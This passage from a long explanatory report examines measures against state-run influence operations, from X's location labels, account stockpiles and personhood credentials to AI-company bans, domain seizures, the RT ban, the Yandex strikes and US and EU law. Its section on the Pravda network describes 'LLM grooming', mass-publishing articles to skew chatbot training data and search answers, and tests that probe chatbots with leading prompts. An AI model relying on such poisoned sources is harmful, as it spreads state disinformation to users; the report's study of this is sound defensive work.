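People can get round X's location labels by using a VPN, which routes their traffic through a server somewhere else. X then shows the server's location, according to Domino Theory. Many of the vendors in the Cambridge study sell a way round these labels. Others rent out internet addresses, sometimes obtained by infecting other people's devices with malware. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) describes action against a website that allegedly sold such addresses in 102 countries.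 The Chinese operators who wrote about American data centres were already using VPNs to reach ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), so avoiding a location label would have taken little extra effort.

The labels still exposed some operators. China blocks X, so ordinary users there need a VPN and usually appear to be in another country. Domino Theory found dozens of accounts labeled "based in" China that posted cheerful stories about Xinjiang. They could presumably connect from China only because the authorities let them. The operators either hadn't thought to hide their location or didn't care.

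Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the labels were 99.99% accurate. On a service with half a billion monthly users, the other 0.01% would be 50,000 people with the wrong label. The labels may also put real Chinese users at risk. X typically shows someone in China who connects through Hong Kong as based in Hong Kong but connected through the Chinese Android app store, so readers and the police can infer that the person may be in China.

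### Old accounts at X

Stricter sign-up rules don't remove accounts that already exist. X tightened its rules after Bier joined in July 2025. On 30 January 2026, he wrote on X that the Chinese government floods the site's search results with pornography during political unrest so that its citizens can't find news. Asked how this could continue despite X's restrictions, he replied that China had "a pool of 5-10 million accounts" registered "before I locked down signup". Domino Theory and Zhang both quote the reply.

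Bier gave no evidence for the figure. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* criticizes X for not releasing data, explaining how it counted the accounts or identifying them. Twitter used to share such material with outside researchers. The attribution to the Chinese government is also open to doubt. Pornographic spam also buried news of China's protests in November 2022, but The New York Times and the Stanford Internet Observatory concluded that the timing was probably a coincidence, because the spam had surged slightly before the protests. Commercial spammers may own many of the accounts.

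The pool's size is at least plausible. X claimed about 1.5 million sign-ups a day in 2023, according to Nairametrics (2023). If one in 20 had gone into the pool, it would have reached 5 million accounts in about two months and 10 million in a little over four.

A stock like this delays the effect of any new barrier, because the operator has already paid for the accounts. Suppose an operator has A accounts in stock and keeps N of them live, each lasting T days. The operator uses up N/T accounts a day, so

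days until the stock runs out = A × T / N

An operator with 200,000 live accounts, the size of the Chinese bot farm that X announced in August 2026, needs 10,000 replacements a day if T is 20 days. A stock of 5 million accounts would last 500 days, and 10 million would last 1,000. For an operator with 40,000 live accounts, 5 million would last nearly seven years. The price of a new account makes no difference until the stock runs out. Many propaganda accounts also last much longer than 20 days, which would make the stock last longer still.

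The formula also shows why sign-up barriers can't replace takedowns. If X only tightened sign-up, operators could keep using the accounts they already have for years. Removing accounts twice as fast would halve that time. Barriers would still help by making new accounts more expensive, because operators could otherwise replace the removed ones for cents.

X can remove accounts quickly when it wants to. In April 2026, Bier said it was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026). That is about 300,000 a day, which would clear the whole pool in 17 to 33 days if every suspended account came from it, though presumably not all of them did, since Bier was talking about bots that spam replies. Weeks later, before the June anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, the activist Zhou Fengsuo complained that porn bots were "more aggressive and far more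 numerous".

Deleting every dormant account would be simpler, but many of them belong to real people. Fortune (2023) reported that when Elon Musk announced a purge of inactive accounts in 2023, critics worried about losing historic posts. Twitter had postponed an earlier purge until it could find a way to preserve the accounts of people who had died.

X could instead check old accounts when they start posting again. BeInCrypto reported that X was preparing to lock accounts that post about cryptocurrency for the first time until their owners verify their identity. If X applied the same rule to long-silent accounts that start posting about politics, using the stockpiled accounts would no longer be free. At 10 cents per phone check, reactivating all of them would cost their owner $500,000 to $1 million, and a $1 fee per account would add $5 million to $10 million. Real people who return after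 a long absence would have to pass the same check.

X's new restrictions seem to include a check on the app itself. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that from late October 2025, people who used modified versions of the X app were getting "attestation" errors, which logged them out or stopped them from adding accounts. Attestation lets a server confirm that a genuine copy of an app is running on a genuine device. This makes it harder for software to pose as thousands of phones, but a farm of real phones should pass the check. Users who had modified the app for their own convenience also lost access.

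Operators who can't open accounts can steal them. *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap*, published in the newsletter aspicts, describes a network that used 27 hijacked Australian accounts to mix posts about local community life with pro-China messages. X suspended the accounts after questions from the news site Crikey. Stricter sign-up checks would not have stopped this, because the real owners had already opened the accounts.

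### Personhood credentials

An operator can buy phone numbers and devices in bulk, and can pay fees for many accounts. A personhood credential is a digital proof that a real person holds an account, without revealing who they are. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue for these credentials in *Personhood credentials*. Their many co-authors include DiResta and researchers from OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace what the person does with it or connect their accounts on different services, even if the issuer and the services work together.

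A typical system could work like this:

1. **Issue.** A trusted organisation, such as a tax office, checks that the applicant is a real person. The check has an offline part, such as a visit in person or a physical document. The credential then goes onto the person's phone.
2. **Prove.** When the person signs up for a service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
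3. **Create a pseudonym.** The phone combines a secret in the credential with the name of the service and runs them through a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one service, and an unrelated one on every other service.

The service can therefore stop a person from opening a second account, or from returning after a ban, without learning their name. Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't get past this check because it can't pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography.

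This would hurt operators more than any other barrier here. Baskayev, the former troll with 20 accounts on one forum, would have had one account, and none after a ban. The operator in the last row of the table would need 96 new people a day to replace banned accounts, or about 35,000 a year. Recruiting that many people quietly would be difficult, whatever each charged.

But a credential shows only that a person holds the account. That person could still lie about who they are or let a language model write every post. If each of their 35 forums counted as a separate service, the three members of Marat Burkhard's team could each have used one credential to open an account on every forum, and together staged the same argument.

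People could also rent out or sell their credentials. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop already doing something similar, selling and automatically delivering TikTok accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check. Someone who sells their only credential gives up more than someone who sells a spare SIM card, so the price should be higher, but poor people would have the most reason to sell.

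State propaganda raises a harder problem, because governments are among the most likely issuers of credentials. A government that runs fake accounts could issue credentials to people who don't exist, and the privacy protections would make this hard for a platform to notice. Rejecting that government's credentials would also shut out the country's real citizens, including the dissidents who most need a foreign platform. Letting people choose among several issuers would help those citizens, but someone with credentials from three issuers could open three accounts.

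Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they call proof of humanity "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identification, biometric checks such as face or iris scans create privacy risks, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Rules that require real names can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously and checking them again from time to time.

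Adler and colleagues accept most of these objections. They say designers would have to ensure fair access, protect free expression, limit the power of issuers and platforms, and guard against attacks and mistakes. But they reply that the alternative may be worse. If AI-run accounts overwhelm online services, institutions may start demanding ID in ways that connect people's legal names to everything they do online. They point to a Chinese proposal for a national system of that kind.

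If the credential is optional, operators can keep running fake accounts without one, though a platform could show readers which accounts have one or rank those accounts higher. Making it compulsory would stop everyone who can't get one or doesn't trust it from posting.

Some governments and companies have begun to build systems like this. Adler and colleagues point to British Columbia's Person Credential as a relevant example and also mention the European Union's digital identity wallets, which EU rules required member states to offer by the end of 2026. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives a similar credential to people who let a device scan their irises, and launched in the United States in 2025. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such a credential reduces fake accounts on a large social network. To have much effect on a stock of fake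 accounts like the one Bier described, a platform would have to ask existing users for the credential as well as new ones. On X, that would mean asking hundreds of millions of people.

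## What can internet services other than social platforms cut off?

An operator depends on other companies besides the platforms where its fake accounts post. RAND's suggestion covered internet providers as well as social media services, and AI companies have since become suppliers that can cut an operator off too. Some propaganda appears only on websites, so social platforms can't remove it.

### What AI companies can see

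OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies can close the account of a customer who uses their models for propaganda. They can also act earlier than social media platforms, which usually notice an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic may see it while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting material.

AI companies also see internal documents that operators would never post. The Chinese operators who wrote about American data centres had ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report, which OpenAI could read but Facebook could not, explained how to keep Facebook accounts from being shut down. It recommended giving personas believable daily lives, having backup accounts, and keeping the accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

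OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. According to one update, a unit had published over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The user had little reason to understate that engagement.

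Bans can be useful even when they don't stop a campaign. In August 2026, OpenAI's investigation of some Russian users' social media comments led it to the fictional "International Burke Institute", whose website articles did not come from ChatGPT. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that Russian operators' updates to their bosses also revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

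But a campaign can go ahead even if an AI model refuses to help. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The posts that OpenAI could still find had almost no audience, and none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views. The takedowns seem to have hurt the campaign more than the refusal did, although it might have failed anyway.

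### What a ban costs

A ban and public exposure changed what the Russian marketing operation Stop News produced but did not end it. OpenAI disrupted the operation in 2024, and it was back the next year with the same fake news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators now asked for far fewer images. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also saw their use of AI-generated images fall sharply after OpenAI and Meta exposed them. But they had added short videos, some made with other companies' tools.

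Switching suppliers is common enough that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes using several models as a growing pattern. Sharing information between AI companies helps to some extent. After OpenAI warned Anthropic about a repeat offender, Anthropic found and banned someone in Kenya who was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50.

Blocking whole countries has not worked well either. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic's models are unavailable in Iran, but operators in all three countries got in with VPNs. The Iranians also used foreign phone numbers to verify their accounts. In a separate hacking case, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, so a banned operator may not need an account of their own.

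A ban may also come after the model has produced the material. The man in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news program through 29 Claude accounts had another script that scheduled videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. Closing his Claude accounts would not cancel the scheduled videos, and only YouTube could do that.

The unsupervised AI network in the earlier worked example had 8,333 accounts, each publishing two posts a day that cost about a cent each to write. At Musser's $6.84 per replacement customer account, an AI company would have to ban the operator after every 684 posts, or about 21 times a day, to add one cent to the cost of each post. That would double the cost of writing but shrink the network by only 14%, to 7,143 accounts.

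Losing access to a model also hurts an operation less than losing an audience. Someone connected to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views. The least viewed came from an account with 827 followers and got 57. Another model could have written similar tweets, but the operator could not have replaced the larger account so easily.

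### Models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models limit how much bans can raise costs. If the operator switched to one that cost 2.4 cents a post, Musser's highest estimate, the example network would have 6,757 accounts, 19% fewer than it started with. Stricter monitoring by AI companies could not shrink the network further, unless the open-weight model's posts were so bad that platforms caught the accounts sooner.

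Some operators have already switched, including those behind the agents built on Chinese models. The Chinese status reports also described experiments with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm them. An operator who rents computers to run such a model still has a supplier, but that supplier does not normally read what its customers' models write.

Yet the operators who attacked American data centres used ChatGPT, even though Chinese models were available and they had to hide their location to use it. OpenAI doesn't know why. The operators may have preferred its English or been used to it. As long as some operators make that choice, AI companies will catch some of them, but probably not the most careful ones.

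### Taking websites offline

Three kinds of company keep a website available, and each can cut it off in a different way. A registrar sells the domain name, a host stores the pages, and internet providers connect readers to them.

In September 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 domains used by Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that imitates newspapers. One was washingtonpost.pm, a copy of The Washington Post's site at an address with a different ending. In such a seizure, a court orders a company that manages the domain to hand over control, and visitors then see a government notice. This works even if the company hosting the site is abroad and ignores complaints.

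However, the operators can buy new domain names. At roughly $10 a year each, replacing all 32 would cost about $320. RAND described this problem when it warned that closing one channel among many achieves little. The campaign's advertisements without links on Meta's platforms didn't need a website.

The cloning of news sites also continues. In *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, Vivdych (2026) reports that a network that had spread fake copies of the German newspaper Die Welt was promoting a fake site of Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, in October 2026.

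A host can sometimes remove much more at once. The French agency LKM ran all of its roughly 70 invented news sites through a single deployment tied to one customer account, so closing that account could have taken them all offline. Anthropic published the deployment's identifier so that other companies could act on it. After a closure, LKM could have moved its 8,913 articles to a new host, but unless it kept the domain names, it would have lost the search rankings it wrote the articles to gain.

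Operators can also turn these powers against their opponents. The Chinese user quoted an official who said operators had forged documents from a US county court and sent them to a social media platform, hoping it would remove a dissident's account. The attempt was never completed, but the official thought it had potential. Hosts and registrars that act on court orders would face the same risk, and smaller ones may have no staff to check whether an order is genuine.

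### Blocking RT and Sputnik

The European Union's ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik came closest to RAND's idea of enlisting internet providers. It took effect on 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and covered television, satellite, websites and social media. Internet providers usually block a site by refusing to look up its address when a customer types its name. Readers can get round this with a different lookup service or a VPN, and the publisher can register a new name.

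RT's German service moved to a series of mirror sites with the same content at new addresses. The EU's sanctions name outlets rather than web addresses, so national authorities and internet providers must work out which addresses to block each time a new mirror appears. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tried to open sanctioned sites through large internet providers in several EU countries, and roughly three quarters of its attempts succeeded.

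Those tests measure whether a site can be reached but not how many people visit it, and a site that opens at a new address may still have lost most of its visitors. The tests also come from only a few countries, and enforcement varied widely between them.

*Censorship in Democracy* (2024), by Marcel Caesmann, Janis Goldzycher and colleagues, came closer to measuring the ban's effect on people. It compared tweets by users in the EU with tweets by users in other European countries, before and after the ban. Tweets by users who had interacted with RT and Sputnik became less pro-Russian, and the most pro-Russian of these users changed the most. Within about two weeks, the whole group's tweets were as pro-Russian as before. Other pro-Russian accounts had become more active, which may have made up for the lost RT and Sputnik content.

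That is a better result than the troll-factory studies suggest, because cutting off a source with a real audience did change what people posted. But the effect faded as quickly as the price rise after Twitter's mass removal of merchants' accounts in 2013. The study can't show what people read or believed, since people can keep their opinions even if they have fewer articles to share.

### The Pravda network

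The Pravda network publishes in bulk on websites and doesn't need fake accounts. Its software copies material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates it and posts it on sites aimed at particular countries. VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted at least 193 sites. The American Sunlight Project estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. That is nearly 10,000 a day, and LKM's agency published fewer than that in total.

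Few people visit the sites, and the American Sunlight Project suggested that they were meant for machines. It called the technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). The articles could affect a chatbot's answers if an AI company trains a model on them, or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. The second route is easier to test because the chatbot often lists the pages it used.

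Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat the network's false claims. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on such claims in March 2025. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, found much less repetition than NewsGuard did. Later that year, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted citations of Russian state media and other sources tied to the Russian state, a broader category.

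| Test | Questions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each put to 10 chatbots in three ways (450 answers) | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions to 4 chatbots, repeated from two countries (416 answers) | 5% repeated disinformation, and 8% cited Pravda or similar sites |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, to 4 chatbots | 18% of answers cited Russian state-linked sources |

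Much of the gap between 33% and 5% may come from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed it was true, and then as someone trying to produce disinformation would. The last two kinds of prompt test what a chatbot can be led to write, but most people don't ask questions like that. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, hostile questions drew Russian sources about a quarter of the time, compared with just over a tenth for neutral ones. NewsGuard also has an interest in the problem because it sells its data to AI companies, though that doesn't make its count wrong.

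Chatbots can also cite a site without endorsing its claims. When chatbots in the study by Alyukov and colleagues cited Pravda sites, their answers usually included a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The citations mostly appeared in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered, gaps the researchers call data voids. If they are right, the network's huge output matters less than the lack of other coverage, and an accurate article on an obscure rumour could do more good than deleting thousands of Pravda pages.

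All three tests used models that AI companies have since replaced, so none of the percentages describes today's chatbots. Chatbot companies can also cut off the network without removing any sites, by excluding its domains from their search tools. This would take little effort because a few companies' chatbots answer most questions. Keeping the claims out of training data would be harder, because Pravda's articles are copies and the originals would remain on Telegram and Russian news sites.

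The Pravda network also picks up material from fake accounts. Before Germany's 2025 election, OpenAI banned a group of users, probably Russian, whose posts on Telegram and X supported the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Security Affairs, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the posts got little genuine engagement but that Pravda echoed them. Deleting the accounts would not remove those copies.

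### Did the strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

In October 2026, many people thought they had seen the most forceful version of RAND's fifth suggestion work. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian search company Yandex. Within a day of the last strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of the AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts got 6.3 million views in total. DiResta (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was among those who promoted the theory. She writes that much of the apparent confirmation was people saying that social media felt more pleasant.

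The main evidence was a real chart from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak. But most of that traffic comes from the crawler that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, which stops when Yandex goes offline. Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* that the chart counted "verified bots", which are automated programs whose owners Cloudflare has identified. These would not include fake accounts posing as American voters on X.

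Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claims against its own records of political communities on social media. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, down 4% from the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts had published a week earlier. That fall was well within the normal range, since the Sunday post count had changed by as much as 38% from one week to the next over the previous 11 weeks. Graphika also found that none of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

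The 4% fall in posts doesn't rule out that a few Russian accounts stopped posting. If accounts that wrote 3% of the posts had all stopped, the change would be too small to distinguish from swings of up to 38%. The number of accounts is a better guide. If a tenth of the 1,037 accounts had depended on Yandex, about 104 would have dropped out, but the total fell by only 15. New accounts could have hidden some of the losses, but nearly as many would have had to appear in the same week.

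Comparing one Sunday with another also matters because activity changes over the week. The drone strikes ended on a Sunday, so anyone who compared that day with the previous Wednesday could have mistaken a quiet weekend for the effect of the strikes. Vivdych reported that LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, looked directly at Russia-linked bot networks and found that they had kept their usual weekly rhythm.

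One of the most widely viewed claims about the AfD had even less evidence behind it. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart in which activity around the party fell by 30% and then 56%, and said it would be telling if confirmed. The chart did not include a platform or source. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity.

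There was little reason to expect the strikes to silence fake accounts in the West, because operators often already route their traffic through other countries and can rent computers there. As Holnburger points out, the strikes may still do serious long-term damage to Russia's digital infrastructure. Some operators may also have lost services they relied on, which the platforms could check in their login records. EU law lets researchers request platform data, but the process is slow and platforms often refuse.

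## Are platforms still willing and legally able to do this?

Outsiders could not settle the argument about the Yandex strikes because only the platforms hold the login records. Takedowns depend on the same few companies, which pay the investigators while the public gets most of the benefit. A company that stopped looking for propaganda networks would lose little, since outsiders cannot count the networks it misses.

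US law lets companies decide whether to remove coordinated fake accounts. The EU requires the largest platforms to reduce the risk from these accounts, but by early December 2026 its regulators had not fined anyone for tolerating networks of them.

### How US cooperation grew

Facebook's owner began publishing reports on influence operations in 2017, after the Russian campaign around the 2016 election. A year later, the RAND report *Countering Russian Social Media Influence* (Bodine-Baron, Helmus and colleagues, 2018) found that the people working on the problem still rarely knew what the others were doing. It recommended a formal system for the US government and social media companies to share information, and more openness about how platforms find and remove malicious accounts.

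Some of this happened informally, when Twitter and other platforms gave outside researchers, and sometimes the public, the posts of networks they had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Most of the networks were foreign, but the researchers also investigated covert campaigns by contractors linked to the Pentagon. According to DiResta, the platforms decided what to remove, and the researchers then examined what the accounts had done and whether anybody had paid attention.

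In 2020, Stanford and three other research organisations set up the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumours about the US election. It took tips from election officials, civil-society groups and the Global Engagement Center (GEC), a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. When posts seemed to break a platform's rules, the researchers sometimes reported them to the platform.

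One project set out to look for foreign interference, and its members expected foreign governments to be the main source of attempts to discredit the election. Most of the rumours came instead from President Trump and people close to him, so the project spent much of its time on what real Americans were saying. The later dispute over censorship grew largely out of that work.

### "Censorship by proxy"

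Critics argue that the government used universities and companies to do what the Constitution forbids it to do itself. Shellenberger (2023), a writer who testified before Congress, called the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) "the center of gravity for much of the censorship". He said emails showed that the agency, which helps protect elections, had created the Election Integrity Partnership.

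Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, made a similar charge against the GEC in August 2026. The office's mandate covered foreign propaganda, and she said it got around that limit by passing Americans' posts to the partnership, which "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation". Her main example was a tip about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed the coming election.

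The constitutional argument applies even without a direct order, because an official who can threaten a company with regulation may get posts deleted just by asking. The people who wrote them may never learn why. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2023, holding that "unrelenting pressure" from certain officials had probably led to the suppression of millions of posts.

These critics would rather answer propaganda than have officials press companies to delete it. Harmeet Dhillon, an assistant attorney general, said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit* (2026), "The proper antidote to speech one doesn't like, is more speech." Rogers welcomed X's August takedown of suspected Chinese accounts as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure as a preferred propaganda response".

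Counterspeech suits a false claim better than a fake crowd, because a good reply to one persona leaves the others still appearing to agree with it. Exposing the accounts as fake addresses the pretence directly, and Paul and Matthews recommended exposure in 2016, but accounts that stay up can keep posting to people who never saw the exposé. Most of the Russian bots that the American Sunlight Project exposed stayed active. X's August announcement wasn't exposure alone, since the company also said that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules.

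### DiResta's reply

DiResta (2026), in *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation*, reports that the GEC sent 15 of the partnership's 639 relevant cases. Thirteen named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as RT. The researchers raised nine with technology companies, and the GEC did not ask anyone to remove anything in any of the 15. The analyst who sent the tip about the video calls wrote that they could not investigate further because Americans might be involved. This happened during Trump's first term, and according to DiResta, lawyers at his State Department had approved it. DiResta helped lead the partnership, so she is defending her own work, but her figures come from records that a House committee released in 2023.

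Rogers had also cited nearly half a million tweets about the video calls. The partnership counted those tweets after the election to measure how far the story had spread, so they were posts that people had shared freely.

The platforms took no visible action on 65% of the links the partnership sent them, labelled 21%, removed 13% and put 1% behind a warning. Most of the removals were simple cases such as phishing and fake official accounts. In 2022, CISA adviser Kim Wyman told reporters in the agency's defence that platforms "make their own decisions", according to PolitiFact's *Partnership targeted election misinformation*.

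The figures are strong evidence against the claim that the GEC used the partnership to delete posts in bulk. They are much weaker evidence on whether the White House or health officials pressured companies over Covid-19, because that pressure would not appear in the partnership's records. It could also have led a platform to change its rules, which a list of reported links would not show. But the lawsuits were about real people's posts on Covid-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop, and nobody in them defended a foreign operator's right to pose as an American.

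### What the courts and settlements changed

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration in 2022, in the case that became *Murthy v. Missouri*. In June 2024, the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out an order that had restricted officials' contact with platforms. To keep the order, at least one plaintiff had to show that the government had caused the removal of their posts and was likely to do so again. The majority found that most plaintiffs couldn't trace any removal to the government, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement. It also called many of the lower court's factual findings clearly mistaken. The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced anyone.

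After Trump returned to office, the Justice Department stopped defending the previous administration's conduct and settled this case and a related one. Two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, had brought the related case with the state of Texas, arguing that the GEC had funded and promoted companies that rated the outlets as unreliable.

| | *Missouri v. Biden*, March 2026 | *Daily Wire v. State Department*, April 2026 |
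|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA | The State Department |
| What they may not do | Threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to get the plaintiffs' posts removed or demoted, or dictate moderation decisions | Use, fund or promote tools meant to suppress, downgrade or fact-check Americans' speech |
| What they may still do | Give platforms information to use as they wish, and say that posts are false | Work on foreign threats, including tools that check whether foreign content is authentic |
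| How long it lasts | 10 years | Until 31 January 2036 |

The two sides disagree about what the settlements prove. Senator Eric Schmitt's office announced in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) that the first one "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". The introduction to the *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana) does quote Trump's accusation of censorship and gives preventing a recurrence as the purpose, but a later clause rules out treating the agreement as evidence or an admission, except where the text explicitly provides otherwise. DiResta (2026) argues in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* that a settlement is weak evidence when the defendant has come to accept the plaintiffs' account and has a political interest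 in losing.

Neither settlement stops a platform from removing fake accounts under its own rules. CISA could still tell Facebook about an Iranian network, and Facebook could still delete it. But investigators often don't know who runs an account until they have finished investigating. If State Department staff build or fund a tool that flags a persona as foreign, and the persona turns out to be a real American, the outlets that sued can demand an investigation and ask for documents. Officials who want to avoid such disputes have a good reason to leave doubtful accounts alone, and AI personas that pass for Americans will increase the number of doubtful accounts.

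### What closed and what is left

Federal agencies had pulled back from their partnerships with technology companies well before the settlements. Lawfare reported in 2024 that they did so under pressure from House Republicans and several states. Before that year's election, the agencies resumed contact with platforms and exposed foreign operations more readily, but they remained wary of addressing rumours that began in the United States.

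Congress ended the GEC's funding in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. The Stanford Internet Observatory also shut down. Stanford had spent a seven-figure sum responding to investigations and lawsuits, a risk few universities would want to take. A court dismissed one of the lawsuits in 2026, after years of evidence-gathering had failed to show that the partnership got the plaintiffs' posts censored.

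The last datasets Twitter gave researchers were on the 2022 midterm networks. It released them the day before Elon Musk bought the company, and X then publicly announced no takedowns until August 2026.

Meta still discloses the most. It now publishes two reports a year instead of four, but they describe individual networks in detail, and the company posts technical traces of the operators online so that others can look for them. It reports that networks have operated from 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Google has published counts of the Spamouflage channels it disabled, which show the scale of its removals but not what the channels posted. After Romania's 2024 election, TikTok promised to improve its detection and labelling of political accounts and to provide a team of 120 experts for elections there.

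The US government may be rebuilding some of what it closed. On 26 August 2026, days after Rogers published her accusations, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate foreign influence campaigns and map bot networks.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies that run these services must assess each year how they could harm society, including elections and public debate, and then reduce the risks. The assessments must consider deliberate manipulation, including through fake accounts and automation. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

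The law requires a company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, but it doesn't say how many fake accounts the company must remove or by when. The Commission therefore has to show that the company's measures fell short, which is harder than showing that a required archive doesn't work. That difficulty probably explains part of the record so far.

| Company | Subject | What the Commission had done by early December 2026 |
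|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fined it €120 million in December 2025 |
| X | Information manipulation | Opened a case in December 2023, with no decision listed |
| TikTok | Manipulation of its recommendations around Romania's election | Opened a case in December 2024, with no final decision listed |
| Meta and TikTok | Researchers' access to data | Issued preliminary findings against both in October 2025 |
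| Meta | Scam advertisements, including those from fake accounts | Issued preliminary findings in December 2026 |

The €120 million fine on X was the first under the EU's Digital Services Act. Part of it concerns fake identities, because X sold the checkmark that users had learned to read as proof of identity. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that the Commission thought this exposed people to scams and impersonation. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, so a European regulator that presses an American platform now has to deal with Washington too. The largest fines have gone to shopping sites. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) shows €200 million for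 Temu and €550 million for AliExpress.

The Romanian case is the closest the EU has come to testing a platform's defences against a political network. Romania cancelled its 2024 presidential election, and the European Commission began investigating whether TikTok had failed to deal with foreign interference. The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024) reports that the case includes the "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of the system that chooses which videos people see. The case was still open in January 2026, when Dan Barna, a Romanian member of the European Parliament, complained that the damage had already happened and that Europe needed "rapid response mechanisms, not post-factum findings". He is right about speed, since a fine two years after a vote can't change what voters saw, though it could still change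 how TikTok prepares for the next election.

On 3 December 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to put in place or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. Meta can still contest this. The case is about fraud, but one of the remedies the Commission suggests, checking who is behind each advertisement, would also hinder propagandists who buy advertisements, as Doppelganger's operators did.

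### What researchers can see

The EU law also tries to replace the voluntary sharing that ended in the United States. Platforms must let qualified researchers study public data, and since 29 October 2025 officially vetted researchers can also request some non-public data. X's failure to provide public data accounted for €40 million of its fine. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. The plan gives researchers free access and removes the ban on scraping (collecting posts with software) from their terms. X has six months to carry it out.

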